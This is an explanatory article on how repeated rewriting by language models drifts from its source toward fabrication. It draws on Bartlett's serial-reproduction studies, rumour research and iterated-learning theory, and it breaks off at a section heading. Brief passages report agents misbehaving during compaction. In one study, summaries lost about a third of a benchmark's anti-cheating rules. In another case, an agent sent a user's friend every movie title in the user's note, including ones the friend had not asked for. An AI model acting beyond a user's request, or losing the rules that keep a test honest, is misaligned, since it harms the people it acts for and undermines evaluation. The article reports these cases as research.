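# Repeated self-revision in language model pipelines and the drift toward fabrication

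## Revision loops and what counts as fabrication

In a revision loop, a language model's text is repeatedly rewritten, by the same model or a different one. Each rewrite is a round. People start such loops when they repeatedly ask a chatbot for a better draft, and automated systems run them without anyone reading the versions in between. The text is usually based on a source, such as a set of notes, a table of data or an earlier document. A loop can bring the text closer to its source by correcting errors, but it can also cause drift, which is change away from the source that builds up over rounds. One form of drift is fabrication, a term that implies no intent to deceive and means that the model makes up a claim that nothing available to it supports and states it as fact.

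### Four kinds of loop

In self-refinement, one model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it. A job applicant who tells a chatbot to write a cover letter, find its weak points and fix them has set up such a loop. The best-known procedure, Self-Refine, was introduced by Madaan and colleagues in 2023 and needs no extra training, only three prompts to the same model. The drafting prompt is used to produce an initial answer. The feedback prompt gives the model the task and the answer and instructs it to write specific, actionable criticism. The rewriting prompt supplies the task, the earlier answers and the criticism, and the new answer goes back to the feedback prompt. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the feedback indicates that nothing needs fixing. This kind of condition is called a stopping rule, and the model or prompt that judges the draft is called the critic.

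The developers compared their method to a person who quickly writes a curt demand for some data, reconsiders, and sends a polite request that greets the colleague by name. That person already knows the name, but a model given only the curt message would have to leave the name out, ask for it or invent it.

Reflexion (2023) and Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) are related to Self-Refine. In Reflexion, a model evaluates its attempt and writes itself feedback for the next one. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its answers against a list of written principles to produce training data. Self-criticism can also make answers worse. *Beyond Output Critique* (Rahmani, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested Self-Refine on an arithmetic puzzle with the small model GPT-4o-mini. One round turned 24 per cent of the answers from right to wrong and 11 per cent from wrong to right.

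A relay is a chain in which each person or model sees only the previous one's version. Psychologists call it a transmission chain, and children know it as the telephone game. For example, one program might condense a press release into a news item, a second might shorten that item for a newsletter, and a third might turn the newsletter into a social media post. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) built relays by having a model repeatedly translate an English text into another language and back. In one of their news items, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten trips through Thai with a small Llama model, the text described a bus being fined $50,000. After a hundred, it described an explosion and a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock.

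When people have a model edit a document repeatedly, each round brings a new instruction. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) gives the example of a non-profit organisation's accounts. The model splits the ledger into separate files by expense category, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. Neither edit should change any amount. If one does, later edits start from the wrong amount, and the user may lack the time or expertise to notice.

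The remaining kind of loop is easy to overlook because people don't think of its text as a draft. It occurs in agents, which are models that work through long tasks in steps, calling software tools and reading what they return. An agent's working history eventually outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how widely used coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, handle this with a process called compaction. Near the limit, the program around the model asks for a summary of the work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary. Each new summary draws on the last, and a long task goes through many rounds. Salle and colleagues found that the first summary already lacked about a third of the rules against cheating in one software-building test.

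Summaries can also gain content. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) reports a case in which a user asked an agent to reply to a friend with the movie titles the friend had requested. The model that wrote the summary gave the next step as sending the movie list. The agent then sent every title in the user's note, including those the friend had not asked for.

These arrangements differ considerably in what the model can see. Self-Refine keeps the task in every prompt, while a relay gives the model only the latest version. Anchoring means providing the original source in every round, or restricting the edits so that the text stays tied to it.

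### Support and truth

A claim is supported when the source, or other evidence the system can consult, backs it, whether or not the claim is true. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, imagines a model that is asked who holds an office today and given a passage that names the previous holder. Copying that name would be faithful to the passage but wrong, while giving the current holder's name would be right but unsupported by the passage.

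The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) separates output that contradicts a source from output that adds to it. If a source says that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, output that names Charles Dickens contradicts it. Output that names Austen and says she completed the manuscript in 1797 adds a date that the source lacks, though the date may well be correct. The usual term for both errors is hallucination, which covers both false and unsupported claims. Unsupported content is a narrower term for claims that neither the source nor any evidence available to the system backs, whether or not they are true.

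It is better to judge a revision loop by whether the source supports its output than by whether the output is true. A loop that preserves a false figure from its source has not added an error. Adding a date that the source doesn't contain is a fault even if the date is correct, because a loop that does this will eventually add a wrong one.

Whether a revision counts as fabrication still depends on the source it is checked against. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models review paragraphs from computer science papers and then rewrite them to answer the review. They counted any doubt that a rewrite took from the review as unsupported, because the model had written the review itself, without new evidence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often withdrew claims while seeing only a single paragraph, which looks like unfounded caution. But when two PhD students compared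 a set of its rewrites with the full papers, they found that most of the withdrawals corrected real overstatements.

A different problem arises when the reference changes with each round. Min and Chen count an entry in an agent's summary as supported if either the agent's tool output or the previous summary establishes it. This suits their purpose of filtering each new summary as it appears, but without filtering, an invented entry that survives one round counts as supported in the next. By their test, 67.7 per cent of the entries listed as open to-dos had no source, compared with 3.4 per cent of the exact identifiers. These figures are upper bounds, because their automatic judge tended to label entries unsupported and because a to-do is partly a plan, which tool output would not be expected to contain. Detecting drift requires comparing every version with the original, as Mohamed and colleagues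 did in their translation chains.

### Four ways to depart from a source

A revision can leave out something the source contains (loss), turn a claim into a different one (distortion), make a claim stronger than the source allows (overstatement), or add a claim the model made up (fabrication). Dropping a hedge such as "may" is an example of overstatement. The paragraph below and its three revisions are an invented illustration.

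> *Source.* In 2019, 212 members of the town library answered a survey about opening hours, few of them under 25. Of the 212, 61 per cent wanted the library open until 8 pm on Thursdays. Staff think later closing may bring in more visitors.
>
> *Round 1, "shorten this".* In 2019, 212 members of the town library answered a survey about opening hours. Of the 212, 61 per cent wanted the library open until 8 pm on Thursdays. Staff think later closing may bring in more visitors.
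>
> *Round 2, "make it crisper and more confident".* In 2019, 212 members of the town library answered a survey about opening hours. Of the 212, 61 wanted the library open until 8 pm on Thursdays. Later closing will bring in more visitors.
>
> *Round 3, "back up the last point".* In 2019, 212 members of the town library answered a survey about opening hours. Of the 212, 61 wanted the library open until 8 pm on Thursdays. Later closing will bring in more visitors, as it did in the neighbouring town in 2017.

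Round 1 drops the warning that young people hardly took part. Round 2 distorts a figure by removing the words "per cent", which turns a majority into a minority, since 61 people out of 212 are 29 per cent. It also overstates the staff's view by turning what they think may happen into what will happen. Round 3 fabricates an example of success in a neighbouring town. The success may have happened, but the source doesn't mention it. A reader who compared round 3 only with round 2 would find the new example but miss the problems introduced earlier.

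A rewrite can also depart from the original by being more cautious. If it adds a doubt that no evidence supports, that doubt is unsupported content, just as an added boast would be. Liao and colleagues sort each of an author's claims by whether the rewrite keeps, strengthens, weakens or drops it, limits it to the tested settings, or retracts it.

### How studies measure departure

The most direct method is to split a text into single claims and check each one against a reference. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, worked it out on short biographies, with Wikipedia as the reference. Their unit is the atomic fact, a short statement with one piece of information in it. Sentences proved too coarse, because 40 per cent of those that ChatGPT wrote mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score is a simple fraction:

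FActScore = supported facts in the text ÷ all facts in the text

The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58 per cent. Such a test is called a grounding check when it is applied to the drafts of an ongoing loop. One reasonable way of splitting the library example into claims gives three supported claims out of three in round 1, one out of three in round 2, and one out of four in round 3.

Round 1 gets a perfect score even though it has lost the warning about young people. Min, Krishna and colleagues point out that their measure captures precision, not recall, so a text with fewer facts can score higher. To find losses, one has to split the source into claims and look for each in the revision. The method also gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong dose lowers the score no more than a wrong adjective does. It also assumes that whether the reference supports a fact is beyond debate, which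 is reasonable for a birth date but not for an interpretation.

Edit distance is much easier to compute. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, and it works well for checking whether a loop is still changing anything. But the size of an edit has little to do with its importance. In a recipe example from Laban and colleagues, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g takes one character and ruins the dish, while changing 200 g to 0.2 kg takes more characters and leaves the amount the same. Measures of word overlap, such as BLEU and ROUGE, have a similar weakness.

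Embedding similarity is meant to compare the meaning of texts rather than their wording. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, with the aim that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Texts can score high despite a serious change in meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) contains a pair of long sentences about research grants that differ only in the words "very well" and score 0.96. When one of the two is negated, the score rises to 0.98.

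Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a working safety check that raised an alarm when the similarity between an instruction and its rewrite fell below 0.60. One rewrite changed an order to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an order to administer it, and the pair scored 0.96. The check caught none of 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, and its scores were worst on changed quantities and on "must" softened to "should". Frias attributes the failure to how people write, since one word can reverse an instruction while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly all the words. The test sets were small and had a single annotator. When Frias held the overlap in wording constant, the two best of nine embedding set-ups distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well, so some embeddings are less prone to this failure than others. Embeddings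 do seem generally weak on numbers, though. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 widely used embedding models on financial text and found that they were generally poor at capturing numerical details such as the difference between 2 per cent and 20 per cent growth.

Entailment comes closer to measuring whether the source supports a revision. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. Researchers test it in both directions, usually with a model trained for the purpose. The library source entails round 1, but round 1 does not entail the source, which shows that round 1 lost information. Dropping a hedge produces the opposite pattern, because "will" implies "may" but not the reverse. Adding a claim without removing anything also produces that pattern, so the test cannot tell overstatement from fabrication. When applied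 to a whole document, the test gives only one result and does not show where the problem is. The trained models can also be fragile. Frias tried one as a replacement for the similarity check. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 on the original test texts and 0.53 on 40 texts from a separate writing session.

The last common method is to ask a language model how well two texts agree. Laban and colleagues compared this method, and the measures that need less computation, with programs they had written for each of 52 document types. The program for recipes, for example, separates the ingredients, steps and tips and compares each part. GPT 5.4, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, agreed most closely with the programs, with a rank correlation of 0.634, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On pairs of similar length, where a large omission could not reveal the difference,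 the correlation fell to 0.474. The programs have gaps too, but a model that agrees with them this loosely will miss some altered amounts.

### The question in exact terms

Any single round removes some unsupported claims and adds others:

unsupported claims after the round = unsupported claims before it − removed + added

Unsupported claims accumulate when revisions add more of them than they remove, but their share of all claims need not rise with their number. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) covers a loop in which models wrote data analysis papers, received scores and feedback, and revised twice. The median paper grew from about 3,600 words to 3,900 and then 4,300. At a constant rate of unsupported claims per word, the last version would contain nearly a fifth more of them than the first, with no change in their share. Condensing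 a paper by cutting supported claims raises the share of unsupported ones, even when the model invents nothing.

In 35 of the 294 revision rounds in that loop, the writer changed no files. A fixed point is a version that the next round leaves unchanged or nearly unchanged. A loop that stays at a fixed point has stopped drifting, but the text still contains any errors it picked up in earlier rounds.

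The question is whether the number or share of unsupported claims rises with each round, and under what conditions. Having to lengthen a text after using up its facts pushes a model toward inventing claims in a way that correcting commas does not. It may also matter whether the model still has the source in context, whether a critic is asking for more, whether new evidence is added between rounds, and how many rounds pass before the stopping rule applies.

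## How stories change when people retell them

In *Remembering* (1932), the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described the two basic designs for studying how stories change when people retell them. In serial reproduction, each person reads the previous person's version and writes it down from memory. In repeated reproduction, one person reads the text once and then recalls it several times, after intervals that range from minutes to years.

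### "The War of the Ghosts"

Bartlett's best-known text is a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts". Two young men go down to a river to hunt seals, and warriors in a canoe invite them to join a battle. One refuses because he might die and his relatives do not know where he is. The other goes. During the fight he hears that he is wounded but feels nothing, and he decides that his companions are ghosts. He returns home and tells his story. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

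Bartlett's English participants made the tale shorter and more ordinary. Canoes became boats, and the seal hunt became a fishing trip. One participant replaced the black thing with foam at the mouth. By the end of one chain, the ghosts had disappeared, the hunters were in a bay with a made-up name, and the man who refused to fight did so because his old mother at home depended on him. The missing ghosts are a loss, the fishing trip is a distortion, and the bay's name and the dependent mother are fabrications. The mother probably began as the relatives in the original, so a few small changes in a row can produce a claim with no apparent source.

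*The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reviews Bartlett's chains and those that followed. According to the review, Bartlett's material lost detail until little more than the gist remained, and participants changed what was left to fit their existing knowledge, which Bartlett called a schema. He also used other material, including descriptions of sporting events, and found that folk tales survived best. He thought this was because people already know how a story usually goes, which helps them rebuild it.

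In later chains, people similarly described everyday events in more and more general terms as they passed the descriptions on, and descriptions of men and women moved toward gender stereotypes. Bayesian models of serial reproduction give a mathematical account of this pull toward what people already expect. But Mesoudi and Whiten discuss a 2001 experiment in which ideas that broke a few ordinary expectations survived better than ideas that broke none. They suggest that such an idea spreads only among people who hold the expectation it breaks. They also cite evidence that too many odd elements make a story harder to remember, and "The War of the Ghosts" had many for an English reader.

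Bartlett chose the tale partly because he wanted material likely to change a great deal as it passed from person to person, as Ost and Costall's *Misremembering Bartlett* quotes him saying. He also thought that experimental conditions encouraged people to shorten a text, although he expected participants to be more careful than in daily life. His book also describes striking cases of accurate memory. One woman recalled two proper names from the tale about ten years after her first test, and a Swazi herdsman could give exact details of past cattle deals. An odd story that strangers write down from memory is close to a worst case, so the amount it changes is a poor guide to retelling in general.

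### Levelling, sharpening and assimilation

During the Second World War, rumours about military losses and shirkers spread through the United States, and the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman used relays to study how such stories change. They set out their method and findings in a 1945 paper, which Schramm (1960) reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, before publishing the 1947 book on rumour for which they are best known. An experimenter or a member of the audience looked at a picture on a screen and described it, with about twenty details, to a participant who could not see it. That participant repeated the description to a second, and so on through six or seven people. More than forty groups took part, including students, soldiers, schoolchildren and police officers.

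Allport and Postman called the shortening of the story levelling. In the 11 experiments they plotted, about 70 per cent of the details disappeared within five or six tellings, with the steepest losses at the start. Toward the end the story hardly changed, largely because it had become short enough to repeat by rote. The last two versions resembled each other more than any earlier pair did.

Sharpening is their term for the prominence that the surviving details gain. One chain preserved the unusual word "remonstrating" throughout. In another case, one large Black man in the picture became four, and a train standing at a station began to move. They also counted added explanations as sharpening. One participant heard a garbled account of a subway scene and concluded that there must have been an accident. Later participants accepted the accident and gave it more prominence.

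Assimilation means that changes follow the habits, interests and expectations of the person telling the story. A Red Cross truck that carried explosives in the picture carried medical supplies in the retelling. A drugstore in the middle of a block moved to the corner, where Americans expect one to be. In the best-known example, the picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with that picture, the razor ended up in the Black man's hand. Allport and Postman thought that hatred or fear might contribute in some cases, but that a familiar stereotype could produce the error even in someone without hostile feelings.

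They also argued that rumours get shorter, contrary to the popular idea that they grow like snowballs, and that the evidence required no separate category of "elaboration". This conclusion depends heavily on how they sorted the changes. Neither the accident nor the chaplain who appeared in retellings of a battle scene was in the original picture, so both are additions, however they are classified. If six of twenty original details survive and someone adds one explanation, one of the seven details in the shortened story has no source.

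Allport and Postman listed five ways in which their experiment differed from ordinary rumour. The participants spoke before an audience, which made them cautious. They gave twice as many details on average without one. They were also told to be accurate, could not ask the previous speaker questions, passed the story on almost immediately, and had no personal stake in it. Allport and Postman expected all these conditions except the ban on questions to make the experimental reports more accurate than real rumours.

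In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumour outside the laboratory and, contrary to the laboratory findings, found no sign that it became distorted. People in everyday life can question the teller and compare several versions, which may help to explain the difference. But Schachter and Burdick also found that people speculated far more, and came up with more new rumours, when the matter was important to them. Someone who checked only whether the original rumour had survived intact would have missed the new ones.

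Psychologists' own accounts of this research drifted too. According to Ost and Costall, Bartlett dropped many of his qualifications when he summarised his results, for instance when he wrote that remembering is "hardly ever really exact". They argue that his experiments support only the milder claim that people reconstruct their memories more often than his contemporaries admitted. Textbook writers relied on his summaries and repeated the overstatement without enlarging it.

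The Allport and Postman study was also distorted in retelling, as Molly Treadway and Michael McCloskey discussed in *Cite unseen* (1987) and *Effects of racial stereotypes on eyewitness performance* (1989). Other writers, relying on inaccurate accounts of the study, had widely cited it as evidence that racial stereotypes cause eyewitnesses to make dramatic errors. But the participants who passed the story along had never seen the picture, so the experiment tested hearsay rather than eyewitness testimony.

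### How much people invent

The additions in Bartlett's experiments may not have been errors of memory. A participant who has forgotten why the second man stayed behind may supply a reason because a story needs one. Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson tested this in 1967, in *Some experiments relating to Bartlett's theory of remembering*, by having people recall "The War of the Ghosts" under instructions that placed more or less stress on accuracy. Stricter instructions reduced the errors, and participants could afterwards identify many of their own additions as guesses. Much of the invention therefore came from people filling gaps because they thought the task called for a complete story.

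The audience can have a similar effect. In chains of five reproductions, people recalled more for a strict audience than for a lenient one. In the same experiment, a familiar urban legend about a vanishing hitchhiker survived better than "The War of the Ghosts", as Bartlett's idea of a schema would predict.

Careful instructions do not prevent every addition, and memory becomes less reliable with time. In *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, Bergman and Roediger (1999) followed Bartlett's procedure closely after several partial replications had failed. Participants read "The War of the Ghosts" and recalled it after 15 minutes and again after a week. Those the researchers could still reach recalled it once more after six months. People forgot more of the story over time, and a growing share of what they recalled was distorted. Forgetting alone can raise that share,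 but at the long delays participants also added new propositions that were not in the story.

Bartlett's participants got worse with repeated recall, but other researchers have found that it improves memory. In 1913 Philip Ballard tested people repeatedly on poetry and found that they recalled more of it on later tests, and a 1974 experiment with pictures had a similar result. Wheeler and Roediger, in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing* (1992), considered whether the material or the timing explained the difference, and found that the main cause was the time between tests. People recover details they missed earlier when the intervals are short, but forget more than they recover when the intervals are long. In all three experiments on this question in the thesis *Reconciling the work of Ballard and Bartlett* (1991), recall improved across the tests within a single session.

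Repetition does not have to damage a text. It can even help if the person can still draw on the original, which the next person in a chain cannot do. *Bartlett revisited* compared the two designs directly, using lists of related words. Recall of the listed words stayed constant when the same people reproduced the list repeatedly, but fell markedly when each person worked from the previous person's list. A word that one member of a chain forgets is lost to everyone after them, whereas someone recalling their own list may remember it on the next attempt.

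### Shortening a text that is still in view

People distort texts even when they can read them as they write, so forgetting cannot explain all of the change in a relay. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) gave paid online workers the abstracts of 16 prominent medical papers on vaccination, breast cancer, heart disease and nutrition, each about 2,000 characters long. One worker shortened the abstract to 1,000 characters, a second cut that version to 500, and others continued to 250, 125 and 64. Each abstract went through eight such chains. The workers could see the text they were shortening but could not copy and paste it.

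Any summary of 64 characters omits most of a 2,000-character abstract, so comparing only the first and last versions would have mixed the effects of shortening and retelling. The researchers therefore had other workers shorten the original abstract directly to each of the same lengths. Because these summaries had not passed through a relay, the difference between the two sets shows what damage the relay added. Few studies of retelling separate the two effects this clearly.

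Annotators judged whether a summary kept each main fact from an abstract in full, kept its essence, left it out or contradicted it. Three people judged every fact. They did not all agree in a third of the cases, and the researchers reviewed the judgements by hand. Some judgements were hard to make because, for example, if a study had 1,067 participants and a summary says a thousand, one annotator may see a rounded figure and another a wrong one.

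The relays did worst on the most important information. Their summaries represented a paper's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length. Later summaries in the chain also contradicted the original more often, especially on outcomes and conclusions. Minor details made up a larger share of what the relays preserved. At 64 characters, facts about the study's participants made up 29 per cent of the fully preserved facts in the relays and 14 per cent in the direct summaries, while conclusions made up 4 and 13 per cent. Someone who sees only a shortened version has less information for judging which of its statements matter most.

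In a study of coffee and the risk of death, coffee drinkers died at a higher rate, but coffee was associated with a lower risk once the analysis accounted for smoking and other factors. In one chain of summaries of the paper, this distinction became harder to follow as the summaries got shorter. The last summary contradicted the paper, though no one in the chain needed to make anything up for that to happen. A smaller error in the same chain changed the number of women in the study from 173,141 to 173,131.

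Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that summaries written from the best version of the previous round preserved most types of fact at least as well as direct summaries did, though they did worse on the conclusion and on what treatment or habit the paper had studied. A good summary in plain language may be easier for a layperson to shorten than an abstract full of jargon. Summaries written from the worst version did badly, so a chain can depend heavily on one careless worker. Among people who worked from the original, those who scored well on a quiz about the topic lost significantly fewer facts. In the relays, the researchers found no significant benefit of topic knowledge for preserving facts. A knowledgeable reader can't restore a finding that an earlier worker has removed, at least not from the text alone.

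In the later rounds, facts survived better from summaries that had kept more of the abstract's key terms than from equally good summaries that had paraphrased those terms. The researchers caution that counting key terms is only a rough way to tell copying from paraphrase.

All of these results concern loss and distortion. The annotators looked for each fact from the abstract in the summaries, so they would have marked down a new claim only if it contradicted one of those facts. If a worker had added that the researchers came from Boston, the annotators would have missed it. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often people fabricate when they can see the text, and the strict length limits left workers little room to do so.

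### Added opinion

When people retell news, much of what they add is opinion. Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim studied this in *The Dynamics of Distortion* (2021). Knowledge at Wharton's *From Facts to Fake News* reports that 11,000 participants took part in ten experiments in which people summarised news for one another. With each retelling, the summaries contained fewer facts and more opinions, and their tone became more negative, even when the original story was positive. The researchers call this change "disagreeable personalization".

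The researchers attribute the drift toward negativity to what retellers are trying to do. *Playing the Broken Phone Game* (Grigorian and Ngoh, 2022), which summarises the study and includes interviews with the researchers, reports that the effect is strongest when retellers believe they know much more than their audience. They want to guide their readers, and negative statements attract attention. The drift can also be positive, as when people emphasised a product's good points because these were more surprising than its faults. Retellers favour whatever seems most likely to hold an audience, which in news is often something bad.

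An opinion added in a retelling is unsupported by the source, but it is not necessarily a fabrication. If someone summarises a product recall and adds "I wouldn't buy from them again", readers can see that the last part is the writer's view. If the next person writes that customers are abandoning the company, the opinion has become a factual claim without any new evidence. The study reports measures of tone, opinion and the decline of factual detail, but not how often opinions become factual claims, so it does not show that news retellers usually invent facts.

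Letting people read the original story reduced the drift but did not prevent it. People may depart from a source because they no longer have it, or because they want the new version to do something the source does not. Bartlett's method combined these two causes. Giving people access to the source separates them, because it helps with the first and has less effect on the second. Grigorian and Ngoh also report that the researchers advise companies in a crisis to keep sending out the original message, so that people do not rely on retellings alone. The researchers advise experts to imagine an audience that knows somewhat more about the subject.

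### What carries over to language models

A model that revises its own draft resembles a participant in repeated reproduction, and a chain of models resembles serial reproduction. Researchers have since built model relays on Bartlett's design. How well the comparison fits self-revision depends on what each prompt contains. A person recalling "The War of the Ghosts" for the fourth time still has some memory of the original tale. A model that receives only its latest draft usually has no access to the source, apart from anything it may have learned about the subject in training, so the process works like serial reproduction even though the same model writes every version. If every prompt includes the source, the model has an advantage over all of Bartlett's participants because it can reread the source each time it revises.

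The forgetting curves don't transfer to language models. Bartlett's participants lost names and events over weeks because their memories faded, but a document in a model's prompt stays intact between rounds. The workers who shortened medical abstracts are a closer parallel, since they too could reread the text they were given. They lost information mostly through brevity and careless reading, and the next worker could not recover it. The direct summaries in that experiment also suggest a way to test revision loops. A tenth draft at half the original length will be missing a lot, so the fair comparison is with a single rewrite to the same length.

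Models plausibly share people's tendency to make a story more familiar. A model learns from its training text which words and facts usually go together, so it may replace an unusual detail with a common one, just as people moved the drugstore to the corner. People also added material to guide an audience or fill a gap, and a model may do the same when told to make a draft more persuasive or more complete. A warning may not work as well on a model as it did on Gauld and Stephenson's participants, who could often tell which parts they had guessed. When a model receives an earlier draft without its source, nothing in the text marks which claims were guesses.

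## The theory of repeated rewriting

Theory can show which outcomes a revision loop allows and what those outcomes depend on, though it cannot predict what a particular model will write. Most of the mathematics is older than language models and comes from information theory and from psychologists' attempts to explain chains like Bartlett's.

### A loop as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. In snakes and ladders, a player's chance of reaching any square on the next throw depends on the square they occupy now, and the route they took to it makes no difference. A relay works in the same way. Its state is the current version of the text, and the model, its settings and the instruction determine how likely each possible next version is:

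P(next version | all versions so far, instruction) = P(next version | present version, instruction)

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) applies this description to loops that repeatedly rephrase or translate a sentence.

In many loops, the state has to include more than the current text. Self-Refine puts earlier answers and criticism into the prompt, so they are part of the state. If a loop alternates between two instructions, the state is the text and the next instruction. A loop that shows the model the source in every round is also a Markov chain, but its transition probabilities depend on the source. If the model isn't shown the source, and two different sources have led to the same version, the probabilities of all later versions are the same for both.

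### What later rounds cannot recover

In the library example, a revision changed "61 per cent" to "61". A survey in which only 61 members wanted later opening could produce the same sentence, so nobody can tell from the sentence alone which survey it describes. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) says that information disappears in this way, when different messages turn into the same message. New information appears when one message can turn into several, but it is not about the source.

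The data-processing inequality makes this exact. It uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the second version depends on the source only through the first, then

I(source; version 2) ≤ I(source; version 1)

Suppose some notes record the day of a meeting, which is equally likely to be Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. The day carries two bits of information. The first version gives only "early in the week" for Monday or Tuesday and "later in the week" for the other two days, which leaves one bit. The next revision may name a day again, which looks more precise, but on average it will be right no more than half the time. If such meetings usually fall on a Tuesday, a model that has learned this pattern can do better by writing "Tuesday". But it would write the same thing if the notes had said Monday, so even a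 correct day comes from the pattern rather than the notes.

The inequality sets a limit, but it does not imply that every round loses information. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had a strong model pass on work briefs, each containing twelve invented facts, with instructions to reissue the whole brief. After six rounds, a reader could still answer at least 97.3 per cent of the questions about those facts in every message format tested.

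The limit also disappears if information about the source can reach a later round by another route. A model may be able to restore a lost line from a famous novel because it learned the book in training. It cannot restore a line from last week's meeting notes this way, but it may be able to reopen the file.

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) divides a planner's risk of a wrong decision into the lowest risk possible with the reports it has and the excess risk from using those reports badly. More reasoning can reduce the excess, but lowering the minimum takes different reports or another look at the records. In one of the paper's problems, two service providers must share a time slot. If they do share one and ten slots remain equally likely, a planner that makes no further checks will name the right slot at most one time in ten, however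 long it reasons. Four checks of the records raise that limit to five in ten. Similarly, a critic that sees only the draft can find a contradiction or an arithmetic error, but it cannot recover a fact that an earlier round left out.

A model may use a source poorly even when the source is in its prompt. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses the data-processing inequality to argue that messages between models cannot contain more relevant information than the full context from which the models wrote them. It also acknowledges that a good short message can work better in practice, because a model may have difficulty finding the relevant parts of a long context. *PACE* (2026) adds that models can exceed this limit when they use external tools or each have a different part of the material.

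How much a summary loses also depends on its use. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) defines the loss as the information in the full context that would have helped the next worker with its task but is missing from the message. By this definition, a summary that omits a price loses nothing if the next worker needs only the delivery date, although in a long loop a later round may need the price.

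### Convergence to the prior

Research on how languages change offers an account of what replaces the lost information. In iterated learning, a learner hears some speech, settles on a language that could have produced it, and speaks that language to the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain leads if the learners follow Bayes' rule:

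P(language | speech) = P(speech | language) × P(language) ÷ P(speech)

P(language) is the prior, the probability a learner assigns to a language before hearing anything. Griffiths and Kalish suggest treating it as a measure of how much evidence the learner would need to adopt that language. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability the learner assigns to the language after hearing the speech. In the simplest case, each learner picks a language at random according to the posterior probabilities.

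Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of a learner speaking a given language then converges to its prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke. The main step of the proof is short. Suppose that the speakers' languages already follow the prior. Averaging the learners' posterior over everything those speakers might say gives

Σ P(language | speech) × P(speech) = P(language)

where the sum runs over all possible speech. The prior therefore reproduces itself. Any other starting point moves toward it, because the first learner's speech enters the chain only once while the prior influences every learner.

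In their worked example, two languages each have a single word and agree on half of the occasions for using it. Each learner hears about one object, and the prior gives language A a probability of 60 per cent. If speakers make mistakes 5 per cent of the time and the first one speaks language B, then by the formulas the next three learners have chances of 36, 50 and 56 per cent of speaking A. The chance then approaches 60 per cent, but the language can still change from one learner to the next. A revision loop could likewise continue to rewrite a text indefinitely after the probabilities of the different versions have settled.

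The proof assumes that all learners have the same prior, learn in the same way, know how speakers produce speech, hear only their predecessor, and choose a language at random from the posterior. It also assumes that the chain can move from any language to any other and doesn't get locked into a regular cycle.

If learners instead always choose the most probable language, about 95 per cent of them end up speaking A in the same example. The figure is the same whether the prior for A is 51 or 90 per cent, so even a slight preference for A can lead nearly everyone to speak it. Under either assumption about how learners choose, the original speech eventually stops affecting the outcome. As *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) puts it, "learners will be taught nothing they don't already know".

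Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, applied the theory to Bartlett's relays. Their participants reproduced the width of a fish that they had seen on a screen for half a second. According to the theory, people combine an uncertain impression with what they expect:

average reproduction = k × width seen + (1 − k) × expected width

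k = 1 ÷ (1 + variance of the noise ÷ variance of the prior)

If the two variances are equal, k is one half. A fish drawn 2 cm wider than expected will, on average, be 1 cm wider than expected in the next version and half a centimetre wider in the one after. With less noise, k is closer to 1 and the drift is slower. A person who saw and remembered the fish perfectly would have no reason to rely on expectations.

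Xu and Griffiths trained two groups on farmed fish with average widths of 3.66 and 4.72 cm, then started chains of 18 people in each group from the same range of widths. The reproductions ended at average widths of 3.20 and 3.68 cm. The group trained on wider fish ended with wider reproductions, as predicted, but both results were well below the averages the participants had learned. Xu and Griffiths attribute the shortfall to a general expectation of narrower fish, which a further experiment without training supported.

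They also ran chains within individual participants, who unknowingly received their own earlier reproductions. These chains ended at 3.32 and 4.01 cm, although the analysis excluded participants whose chains had not converged, and this exclusion favours the theory. Using one person or several should make no difference if each reproduction depends only on the one before it.

### Where language models break the assumptions

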